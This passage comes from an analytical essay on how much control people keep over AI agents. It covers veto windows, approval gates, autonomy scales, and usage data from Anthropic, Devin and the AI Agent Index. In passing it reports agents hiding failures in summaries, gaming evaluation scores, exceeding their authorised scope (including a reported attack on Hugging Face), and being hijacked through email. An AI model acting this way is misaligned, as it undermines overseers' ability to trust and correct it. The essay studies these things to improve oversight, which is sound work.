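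The Defense Science Board (2005) called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and said that operators had learned to trust the software. This protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nine enemy missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With those numbers, even a very small error rate can cause friendly deaths. The board recommended more oversight and control by operators. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing had already advised running Patriot manually.

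But a strict approval requirement has its own dangers. After the second loss, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific permission. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at the targets Patriot was defending, so the effect of the delay was never tested. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since the units had engaged all nine missiles and none had caused damage.

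Patriot also shows how hard it is for operators to stay attentive. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### Countdowns in agent products

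The coding agent Devin proposes a plan, waits thirty seconds by default for feedback, and then proceeds, according to *Interactive Planning*, a documentation page from its maker, Cognition. A user can click "Wait for my approval" to turn this veto window into an approval gate.

This may no longer describe the product. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced that Devin would wait for approval when it was unsure of its plan and otherwise proceed automatically, taking any feedback later. It also said that Cognition would retire the setting that controls whether Devin proceeds by itself. But in July 2026 the documentation still described both that setting and the thirty-second wait.

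A user can read perhaps 120 words in the thirty seconds before Devin starts on its plan, and the plans often include code snippets and file references. To check a plan properly, she will have to pause the countdown. The short wait does little harm, though, because she can still correct Devin while it works and reject the code at the end. The wait is more useful for inviting comments than for protecting against a dangerous plan.

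The design in *Devin 2.1* uses the agent's own confidence, rather than a timer, to decide whether it can proceed without a reply. Devin waits for approval when it is unsure and goes ahead immediately when it is confident. Cognition says that Devin's work was twice as likely to end in an accepted change when its confidence was high as when it was low. That makes confidence a useful signal, but Devin would also go ahead immediately with a wrong plan if it was confident in it.

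Other companies simply require users to approve plans. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, says its agent won't edit anything in plan mode until the user selects "Approve plan". In xAI's *Plan Mode*, a coding agent also drafts a plan for approval before it edits. Stop buttons are common too. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a Claude Code user can pause or stop the agent at any time.

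Documented countdowns seem to be rare in deployed agents. Devin's is the only one easy to find in a maker's own documentation, although nobody appears to have made a full count. This weakens one part of Falconer's forecast, since acting unless vetoed was one of the three forms he expected most agents to take. Countdowns are probably rare because they slow the agent down and help mainly when the user is away from the task but can still receive a message. A user at her screen can interrupt without one, and a user who has gone to lunch won't see it.

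### Do interruptions show that people are watching?

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without step-by-step approval. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

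This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the approval prompt, whereas someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if experienced users object no more often than new ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its default settings may account for part of the pattern, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who found the agent frustrating may also have given up before their fiftieth session, so the experienced group could differ from the beginners in other ways.

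The reasons for interrupting don't all suggest supervision either. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions for Anthropic:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change what they were asking for | 5% |

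About a third of interruptions corrected or informed the agent. If the share is the same for experienced users, they interrupted for this reason in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed a correction, so we can't tell from this figure whether people caught most of the mistakes or very few. Researchers could test this by planting a harmful step in the middle of a long turn, similar to the command planted in Anthropic's approval study.

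Independent data suggest that users mostly correct agents after they finish, rather than by interrupting them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, mostly in Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns. This rate was stable over calendar time, which doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about individual experience. After the agent had finished, users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns. They did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code.

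Users objected after the agent's turn about ten times as often as they interrupted it. This makes sense because the median turn lasts 20 seconds in Baumann and colleagues' data and about 45 seconds in Anthropic's, so waiting for the end is easier than stopping the agent halfway. These users are early adopters and a language model classified their replies, but the gap is too large for modest errors to explain.

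The two studies also differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

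An agent also has to respond well once a person interrupts it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents on websites by changing the user's request 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through a task. The large model Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the change came late, apparently because it could reuse what it had already done. Smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse the later the change came. Someone who spots a problem late may therefore do better to restart a weaker agent than to redirect it.

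### When undoing is enough

Programmers can object afterwards because they can usually restore the old code. The same three chances apply to a reversal window, which starts later and lasts longer than a veto window. Mistakes are also easier to notice and recognise once they have consequences. The shop owner might skim past an announcement that the agent will delete a folder, but she will notice it's gone when she needs it. If it has been in the bin for less than 30 days, she can get it back.

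The model also needs a factor for how much of the harm she can undo. Restoring the folder might undo all of it. Cancelling a £212 ticket for a £40 fee recovers most of the money, but a follow-up email can't undo the disclosure of one customer's address to another. The agent's access also matters, because an agent that can empty the bin can end the reversal window.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, appear irreversible. The estimate is based on Claude's judgements of just under a million tool calls. Claude had limited context, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The estimate suggests that reversal windows could cover most of what agents do, provided that someone notices the mistake before they close. The few irreversible actions would need some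 form of control beforehand.

### Where a veto window fits

For those actions, the choice between a gate and a veto window depends mainly on what should happen when nobody answers. If the finance director is ill for a day, a gate delays every good payment, while a veto window lets every bad one go out. Suppose one payment in 100 is bad and each late good payment costs £5 in fees and annoyance. The gate then costs £495 per 100 payments, so the window is cheaper only if the average bad payment costs less than £495.

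A veto window therefore suits actions that can wait a while, that are few enough for someone to read, and that would cause problems if they were held until someone approved them. The agent might list a dozen routine payments to known suppliers at nine in the morning and send them at four. The director needs less than half an hour to check them at two minutes each, and the suppliers get their money even if she is ill. A £20,000 transfer to a new account should wait for her approval, because a delay does little harm and she may never recover the money. Renaming files needs neither a veto window nor approval, since she can change the names back.

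## Full autonomy and how to tell it apart

An agent that renames files without asking isn't fully autonomous if its user can still steer it, for instance by telling it halfway through to use different names. But people also use "fully autonomous" in other ways, and an agent can meet one of those definitions even if its user approves every step.

### Definitions that disagree

The person cannot steer the agent at level 10 of the ten-level scale or at L5 of the five-role scale, but at L5 Feng and colleagues still give her a log and an off-switch. In his VentureBeat essay, Falconer shortens L5 to an agent that pursues a goal and reports its progress and results. His summary omits the person's inability to steer the agent, which matters more because an agent can pursue a goal and report on it while still taking corrections.

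Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, awards stars instead. This is the scale in Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025):

| Rating | What the model does | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| No stars: simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect what the program does next | Every function, and when it runs |
| One star: router | Chooses between paths that the developer laid out | Every function |
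| Two stars: tool call | Chooses how to carry out a function | Which functions exist, and when they run |
| Three stars: multi-step agent | Chooses what to do next and whether to continue | The general functions available |
| Four stars: fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | At most, a general description of the functions |

The star scale compares the model with the developer who built the program around it. It leaves out the user, so a rating doesn't show how much control the user has. Suppose the furniture shop's owner asks a coding agent to find customers who appear twice in her records, and she has set it to ask before every step. The agent writes a short program and shows it to her. She refuses because the program would merge the duplicates as well as list them, so the agent writes another. The agent gets four stars and the name "fully autonomous" because it creates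 and runs new code. But it is at level 5 of the ten-level scale because it runs nothing without her approval.

The scales can also disagree in the other direction. Hugging Face describes a system that monitors a refrigerator and buys whatever is running out, without the owner's knowledge. It could do this with a camera and an online shop, without writing new code, so it would get three stars at most. On the ten-level scale, it would be at level 9 or 10.

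Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* also gives its top rating to agents that act by writing code, but calls them "code agents", which is a better name. The ability to write code matters for security, because an agent that can write its own programs isn't limited to the tools its developer chose. However, it doesn't determine who can stop the agent or change what it does.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the star ratings but adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". The shop's coding agent wouldn't meet that definition if it could run only what the owner approved. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for an AI that can develop its own objectives and works without responsible human oversight. An L5 agent that books a trip to Lisbon doesn't meet this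 definition, because the traveller gave it the goal.

### Five questions about an action

Since the label means so many things, it is more useful to ask about a particular action:

1. If the person stays silent, does the action go ahead?
2. Does she learn of it before it happens?
3. Can she change it, or only stop everything?
4. Does she have the time and knowledge to judge it?
5. Can anyone undo it?

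An agent is fully autonomous in an action if it goes ahead without the person overseeing it and she can't change the action, even if she has an off-switch. An off-switch alone gives her little control, because using it often stops too much other work. If a shop owner can stop one clumsy reply only by shutting down an agent that is also answering 200 other customers, she will usually let the reply go out.

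If the person overseeing an agent doesn't hear of an action in advance, her silence is no evidence that she agrees with it. Her ability to judge an action also depends partly on what she does between decisions. *Automation*, a chapter of the FAA's design standard, requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively. Someone who has watched an agent for six hours without doing anything may have plenty of time to judge its next action but know too little to judge it well. If she misjudges an action that can be undone, she can still correct the mistake.

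These questions cover control and knowledge, two of the three conditions for a centaur arrangement. The test for the third, contribution, is whether the results would be any different without her.

### Five hard cases

| | If she is silent | Does she know beforehand? | Can she change it? | Can she judge it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that each new email triggers | It goes ahead | No | Only the rules for later emails | The rules, but not each reply | A label, but not a sent reply |
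| Overnight coding agent | It works all night, but the code waits for her | Only of the finished change | Yes, in the morning | If the change is short enough to read | The code, but perhaps not effects elsewhere |
| Agent with an automated check | It goes ahead if the check allows it | Only if she is watching | Yes, by interrupting | If she is watching closely | Usually |
| Agent under another agent | It goes ahead if the supervising agent agrees | Usually not | Only if she can instruct one of the agents | Mostly from a summary | Depends on the action |
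| Person who approves everything | It doesn't happen | Yes | Yes | She can't, or doesn't try | Depends on the action |

Suppose the shop's agent starts whenever an email arrives, works out what the customer wants and replies. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. That definition is hard to apply here because the owner set up the agent months ago, but a stranger's email triggers it. For any single email, the agent is fully autonomous. The owner wrote its rules, but she can't control the reply and doesn't know about it until the customer has it.

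Over a month she may have much more say, because she can read the log, notice that the agent keeps promising deliveries on Sundays, and change its instructions. If she does this regularly, all three conditions hold for the service as a whole, as they did for the finance director who set limits on payments. If she never opens the log, she contributes only her original rules. She also runs a risk that the finance director may not, because anyone who can send an email can start the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn of hijacking, in which an outsider instructs an agent to pass on confidential information. An owner who approved each reply would have some chance of noticing this.

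Several companies already leave coding agents to work alone and review the results later. According to Anthropic, research agents at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, try overnight to raise evaluation scores and return finished pull requests by morning. An engineer then decides whether the company uses the code, but she had no control over the commands the agent ran to produce it. That hardly matters if the agent worked in a sandbox, but if it could reach the company's live systems, her review comes too late to stop anything it did there.

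The engineer sets the goal and can reject the result. It is less certain that she knows enough about the result to judge it, especially when the agent's task is to raise a score. The agent might use a method that works only on the test cases, and she would discover this only by reading the code as well as the score. Anthropic doesn't report how thoroughly Nuro's engineers read the code.

With an automated check, the user may still get some approval requests. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if its check blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session. At Gusto, a payroll software company, the check has blocked at least one call in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. In an example from Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check blocked it because the role went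 far beyond the request.

While the user is at her screen, she can interrupt and redirect the agent, so she has control and the agent isn't fully autonomous. She has knowledge only if she watches what it does. If she goes home and can't be reached, the check still restrains the agent, but nobody is in a centaur arrangement with it until she returns. The check may well make the work safer than her supervision does, as Anthropic's tester study suggests, but it doesn't give her a part in the work.

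The five-role scale can be misleading when there are two agents, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI. One agent could ask for approval, as an L4 agent does, and get it from a second agent with no person involved. To see whether a person has a say, it helps to treat the two agents as one system and ask what she can do about its actions. She has control if the supervising agent refers important decisions to her, or if she can give it instructions. But she may know only what she reads in that agent's summaries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports, and suggests checking such summaries against the raw logs.

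They also discuss "guardian agents", which would look for signs that a person's oversight was getting worse and then alert or help her. A guardian agent could strengthen her knowledge, whereas an agent that approves actions on her behalf makes her knowledge irrelevant.

Like the accounts clerk, a person who approves everything has formal control but neither of the other two conditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest ways for an employer to recognise this. The time she spends on each review might fall while her approval rate stays the same, or might not rise when the agent's work gets more complicated. She might stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. The employer can also plant errors and give her a break, different duties or more training if she misses them.

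They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the records to judge her performance. The monitoring may also stop working once she knows about it. If the company times her reviews, she can leave each invoice open for a minute before she clicks "approve".

### The argument against building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues, who were all at Hugging Face when they wrote their 2025 paper, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their argument has roughly five premises:

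1. Autonomy comes in degrees, and each increase passes some control from people to the system.
2. As people give up control, the risks to them grow.
3. An agent that can write and run its own code without limits may be able to override human control altogether.
4. Even well-engineered systems can make catastrophic errors for trivial reasons, so people need to be able to say no.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, and agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

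The first premise is true of most scales, but on the star scale mainly the developer gives up control. A user can get some of that control back through an approval gate, as the shop owner did with her coding agent.

For the second, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them by 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy. They found that for privacy, safety, security and flexibility, the risk grows with autonomy. An agent with access to a bank account can buy things more easily but could also empty the account. For five other values, including efficiency and assistance, the benefits can grow as well as the risks. This is a careful survey of what could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often those things happen. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their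 authorised scope, including in the incident covered in Schneier on Security's *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026). These disclosures show that agents can exceed the limits people set, but not that the danger rises with each level of autonomy.

The third premise depends on the definition of full autonomy. If writing and running new code is enough, the argument rules out even the coding agent that waits for the shop owner's approval. Mitchell and colleagues can't intend that, since they favour agents that keep some human control. If the code has to go beyond every limit, the premise is nearly true by definition, and few people would defend building such an agent. Most of the difficult cases fall between these definitions, where developers have set limits that might not hold. Mitchell and colleagues recognise this problem and call for new ways to verify that an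 agent can't override its constraints.

The example for the fourth premise is a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. This second source of information gave them a good reason to say no. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have refused, but had no such check. The premise therefore supports giving people time and knowledge as well as a veto.

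Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Mitchell and colleagues consider the view that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They reply that even if someone builds it, people should keep some control over it. That is a good answer if such an AI could do nearly as much good under human control, but they don't show that it could.

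Other opponents of full autonomy disagree about how long the case against it will last. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings is too risky at this stage of development, a conclusion that better agents could change. Adewumi and colleagues oppose full autonomy permanently because they think some of their 12 arguments, which range from job losses to a threat to human existence, will always apply.

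Adewumi and colleagues also answer the objection that progress would be faster without people. They argue that removing people would leave them with nothing meaningful to contribute and take away their autonomy. This is a reason to care about human work, but it doesn't refute the claim about speed. They also leave developers to decide what "responsible human oversight" means in each case, so a company could claim to follow their advice even if its human reviewer approves everything.

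### Closed environments and complicated work

Feng and colleagues are also wary of L5 agents but make an exception for closed environments. For example, an investment firm might let an agent try thousands of trading strategies overnight in a simulated market. The agent can lose only imaginary money, and deleting the simulation undoes everything it did. Mitchell and colleagues' second premise barely applies here.

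This works only if the environment stays closed, and an agent that can write code may find openings that its developers missed. The firm also has to use the results outside the simulation to benefit from them. If it trades real money on the winning strategy without checking it, the agent affects the real market. If an analyst tests the strategy first and can reject it, she helps decide the outcome, even though the agent worked alone all night.

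Their other exception is for work so complex that a user would only make the result worse. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined give this some support, since people working with a stronger AI did worse on average than the AI alone. But those experiments mostly had a person make the final decision on individual answers, so they don't show that people make things worse by setting an agent's goal, limiting its budget or telling it to stop using a particular source. The finance director can do all of this without reviewing individual invoices, so the exception supports removing approval gates more than it supports L5.

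It is also hard to know when the exception applies. Feng and colleagues say it may be possible to show that a user's intervention makes the result worse, but that requires a way to tell good results from bad ones without relying on the user. A company can use old invoices that its auditors have already checked to test this for invoice processing, but for a 20-year investment plan it might have to wait 20 years to see the results.

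### Can nominal control be worse than none?

The usual case for human control still holds outside these two exceptions. A more awkward objection is that people may have only nominal control over semi-autonomous agents, which could be more dangerous than having no human control at all.

Research on automation gives some reasons for this worry. Norman, in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argues that the trouble comes from intermediate automation, which can take over people's work but gives them too little feedback to cope when conditions exceed its abilities. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning people from active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for what the system does.

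Whether nominal control is worse than none depends on what it replaces. An inattentive person can add a little to an automated check, as in Anthropic's tester study, but does harm by overruling a better check or by leading the company to think it doesn't need a better one. For example, if a company's auditors accept a clerk's approvals as proof that someone examined each payment, when they would otherwise have checked a sample themselves, the company would be safer without the approval step.

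Careless approvals could also make the agent worse. Developers often train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a possible loop in which tired users approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, training rewards such plans, and users then find it even easier to approve the next one without thinking. They don't claim to have observed the whole loop in a product.

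Mitchell and Ghosh also wrote the 2025 paper, whose fifth premise compares full autonomy with agents that people partly control. In the later paper, they and Passi argue that present methods of overseeing agents wear down the skills overseers need. If they are right, semi-autonomous agents are safer than fully autonomous ones by a smaller margin than the 2025 paper suggests.

Some of the evidence concerns agents directly, such as the finding that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The evidence that skills decline over time is less direct, since much of it comes from other forms of automation, people's own reports, or early studies of chatbots. One of these early studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is only indirect evidence about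 whether a clerk can still recognise a forged invoice after a year of approving payments.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Agents are also changing faster than researchers can study their effects on people. They accept that better explanations and logs will help, but not that these will solve the problem, because an explanation can be wrong or can sway the reader's judgement, and no interface can make up for exhaustion or a lack of expertise. They also doubt that better-aligned models will soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because inattentive users give developers poor feedback for training those models.

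Their remedy is to improve the human role. A reviewer might write down her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, or examine related actions together instead of approving them one at a time. Employers could limit the length of her shifts, drop targets that reward fast approval, and make sure she doesn't benefit personally when the agent's work is approved. Breaks, shift limits and audits don't depend on her noticing that her attention has slipped.

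They present these measures for developers and employers to try, and say researchers still need to evaluate them with agents. Users may also resist the measures, because early evidence suggests that people like systems less when they have to think harder to use them. For the accounts department, the most useful measure might be to have the clerk match invoices without the agent one morning a week. The company would lose a few hours of automation, but the clerk would stay familiar enough with the suppliers to notice when an account number had changed.

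## Where deployed agents sit

If the clerk matches invoices himself on Monday mornings and leaves them to the agent for the rest of the week, a survey could count his employer either as a company that keeps people involved or as one that lets an agent run alone. Falconer's forecast that most agents will fall between the extremes is similarly hard to test, because "most agents" could mean most products, most actions, most working sessions or most companies.

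### What to count

The furniture shop shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the owner now has three agents (the figures are invented).

| Agent | Sessions a day | Tool calls a day | Owner's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies to customers | 20 | 60 | Edits and sends each reply |
| Orders stock | 5 | 40 | Approves each order |
| Checks competitors' prices overnight | 1 | 900 | None until she reads the results |

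She takes part in the work of two of the three agents and in 25 of the 26 sessions (96%), but those sessions contain only 100 of the 1,000 tool calls. A survey of companies would count the shop both as one that approves its agents' actions and as one that lets agents run unattended.

The best count depends on the question. Counting products suits a buyer, who wants to know what each one allows. Counting tool calls may be more useful to someone worried about accidents, since any call can go wrong, although one payment may be more dangerous than 900 price checks. Counting sessions comes closest to how people experience working with an agent.

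Each count also needs to test both claims in the forecast, that most agents stop short of full autonomy and that they suggest actions, ask for approval or leave time for a veto.

### Thirty products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* rates 30 products on the five-role scale, as they stood on 31 December 2025.

| Kind of product | Number | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications that can use tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
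| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Platforms on which companies build agents | 13 | L1 to L2 while someone designs the agent, often L3 to L5 once it runs |

The chat assistants Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message, so the user can regularly redirect them. But one product can cover several levels. An ordinary chat is at L1, while a "deep research" request in the same window can range from L3 to L5. ChatGPT Agent, which asks before a checkout, ranges from L2 to L4. Its users may not realise when a request will have effects outside the chat. For example, "find me a cheap sofa" might produce a list, while "get me a cheap sofa" might fill a shopping basket.

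Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, is at L4 to L5. Once the user sends a request, she can't easily steer the agent until it finishes. The same is true of five of the 30 products, two of which are browser agents.

HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for sales and customer service teams, has two very different ratings. An employee builds an agent by filling in a template, and the Index puts this stage at L1 to L3. When a change in the company's data later starts the agent automatically, it runs at L5. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but these automatic agents can work in the background without it. (They mostly use the company's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they could do elsewhere.)

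Breeze's two stages should be rated separately rather than averaged, because the employee makes many decisions while building the agent but has no part in what it does when a customer's record later changes. The Index lists six other platforms whose agents can start in response to an event, such as a new email, and finish the task without human involvement. They include Google's Gemini Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

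Seven enterprise platforms, including Breeze, can run agents with nobody involved during the task, and five products give users no easy way to steer. Two of those five are browser agents and the other three may be among the seven platforms, so between nine and twelve products fit at least one of these descriptions. That leaves roughly 18 to 21 of the 30 products that seem to stop short of full autonomy. The project's website, AI Agent Index, gives a slightly higher count of 13 products at "frontier levels of autonomy", but this includes ChatGPT Agent, which only reaches L4.

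The researchers' rules make this a fairly hard test of the first claim. The researchers included only products that could reach at least L2, which excluded software that only makes suggestions, one of Falconer's three forms. They also excluded tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. For platforms, they assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, even though many customers may leave the approval step on. If most products stop short of full autonomy under these rules, most products on a broader list probably would too.

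The Index reports that three developer tools require explicit confirmation for sensitive operations, and four browser agents require it before high-risk steps such as payments. Such a product may still take 50 actions between one request for confirmation and the next.

The ratings also come from public documents and demonstrations, not from tests. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. These limits matter most for features that companies may have built but not described. Twenty products document a way to pause or stop the agent, while four that act autonomously, including Breeze, document none. Some of those four products may still have a stop button, but users of any product without one have less control than an L5 user, who has an off-switch.

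Finally, the Index counts each product once, whether it has a thousand users or hundreds of millions. It shows which products are on the market, but not how people use them.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic measured use more directly in February 2026, with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. It estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Claude classified the calls by human involvement and safeguards. A person appeared to be in the loop for 73% of them, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

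The 73% supports the first claim, but it includes every call in which Claude judged that a person seemed to be involved in any way, not only actions that people approved. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates comments reads text by people who have no control over the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

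There is also an error in the other direction, because Anthropic sees the calls to its model but not everything its customers build around them. An insurance company's agent might assess a claim with no person visible in the calls, and an employee might then read the assessment before the company pays. So the other 27% of calls aren't all fully autonomous.

The 73% and an earlier figure that seems to contradict it could both be right. Anthropic had classed 77% of business uses of its API as automation, compared with about half of the use on its chat site, Claude.ai. If the furniture shop puts an agent on its website to answer questions about deliveries, it has automated the job, but a customer takes part in every conversation. She can correct the agent about her address, but she can't tell whether it has promised her a delivery slot that doesn't exist, and she isn't there to supervise it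 on the shop's behalf. In many of the tool calls counted as having "a human in the loop", the human may be a customer like her.

It is also unclear how many calls had both a person and a safeguard. If both percentages are right, at least 53% did, and at most 20% had neither. The calls with neither could include some from the most worrying agents, or they could come mostly from low-risk programs, such as ones that look up the weather.

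#### Simple and complex tasks

People were visibly involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer).

Anthropic offers two explanations. Complex tasks take more steps, so approving each one is less practical. They may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Either would mean that people are often absent from work that is hard to check afterwards. It is much harder to check whether a compiler works than whether a one-line change is correct.

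However, complex tasks aren't always risky ones. Anthropic also had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions:

| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a computer system is running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
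| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. A sensible designer would choose roughly this pattern, since a leaked medical record does far more harm than a missed meeting reminder. The risk score for cryptocurrency trading looks low for an activity that can lose money quickly, but Claude couldn't tell whether the trades were real. The scores are better for comparing groups than for deciding whether any one group is safe.

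The sample is also biased towards busy agents because Anthropic drew it from tool calls. An agent that edits files all day counts for far more than one that sends a single invoice, just as the price checker dominated the furniture shop's total. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sample also covers only one company's models. It is good evidence about what Claude was doing through the API in the winter of 2025–26, but weaker evidence about agents in hospitals or accounts departments.

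### Sessions and settings

It is easier to see how much autonomy people choose to give an agent in Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow whole sessions. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had used it 750 times.

So even very experienced users kept some form of approval in more than half of their sessions. Some may have wanted it, while others may never have changed the setting, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. The rise in automatic approval with experience could mean that people came to trust the agent, or that they had wanted fewer prompts from the start and took a while to learn how to turn them off.

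By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. This figure covers all users, so it doesn't show whether the share has risen or fallen since the earlier study, which reported separate figures for each experience level.

It also understates how much ran without approval. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some rules allowed every command. Many others allowed any program in a particular language, such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. A session with such a rule may begin with prompts on but show the user very few. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

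The sessions are still not fully autonomous, because a user at her screen can interrupt, and experienced users did so in about 9% of turns. But her role no longer fits any of the three forms in Falconer's forecast, because the agent doesn't suggest an action, ask for approval, or announce what it will do and then wait.

Anthropic's figures cover only interactive sessions. They exclude runs that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard, which are the most likely to be fully autonomous. A sample limited to interactive sessions will naturally show most agents working with a person present.

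Most turns, or stretches of unsupervised work, are short, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. These long turns then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length is a rough measure, since a faster model can do the same job in less time.

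Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with staff stepping in less because the agent needed less help. Anthropic goes further and says that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It may be right, but it sells the models, and fewer interventions don't show that staff caught every mistake.

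### When the default changes

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API users still had to choose it, though Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. Administrators can require a different setting across their organisation or turn the check off.

What this does to a person's role depends on how she worked before.

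| Before the change | With the automated check | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| She approved most actions | Software reviews them | She loses a decision, though she may have been making it by reflex |
| She had written a rule allowing any Python program | The check ignores the rule | Software reviews actions that nothing reviewed before |
| She had switched off all prompts | Software reviews actions if she accepts the new mode | The agent is more restricted, and her role is the same |
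| She or her administrator had fixed a setting | No change unless one of them chooses it | None |

The effect of the change therefore depends on how people handled the prompts before. Users who had switched them off get an agent under tighter limits if they accept the new default, but anyone who carefully read every command loses the veto over each one unless they change the setting back.

The check also leaves a few decisions to her. For example, it never allows an action that would send code or secrets somewhere outside, so to do that she has to leave the mode or run the command herself. This returns the agent to suggestion for some of its most dangerous actions, while it does everything routine without asking.

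On 22 October, Anthropic announced that new sessions in most of its Claude apps would get the same default from the following week, on the same three plans. This could matter more than the change in Claude Code, since an email to a client is harder to undo than a change to a program. The results Anthropic published with the first change, including the study with planted commands, cover only Claude Code. Anthropic says it used findings from its tests before that change to strengthen the check across all its products, but it gives no results for the other apps.

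Defaults are a better guide to ordinary use than a list of features, because many people keep whatever setting they are given. But one company's change doesn't establish a trend. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has modes called Auto-review and Full Access, but that doesn't show which one a new user starts in. The Index's findings on Google and Microsoft date from the end of 2025 and mostly describe what their products can do. This evidence doesn't establish the defaults for new users of Google, Microsoft or Cursor agents in late 2026. At least one large vendor, HubSpot, had made the opposite choice for business customers and required approval by default, although it allowed exceptions.

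### Inside companies

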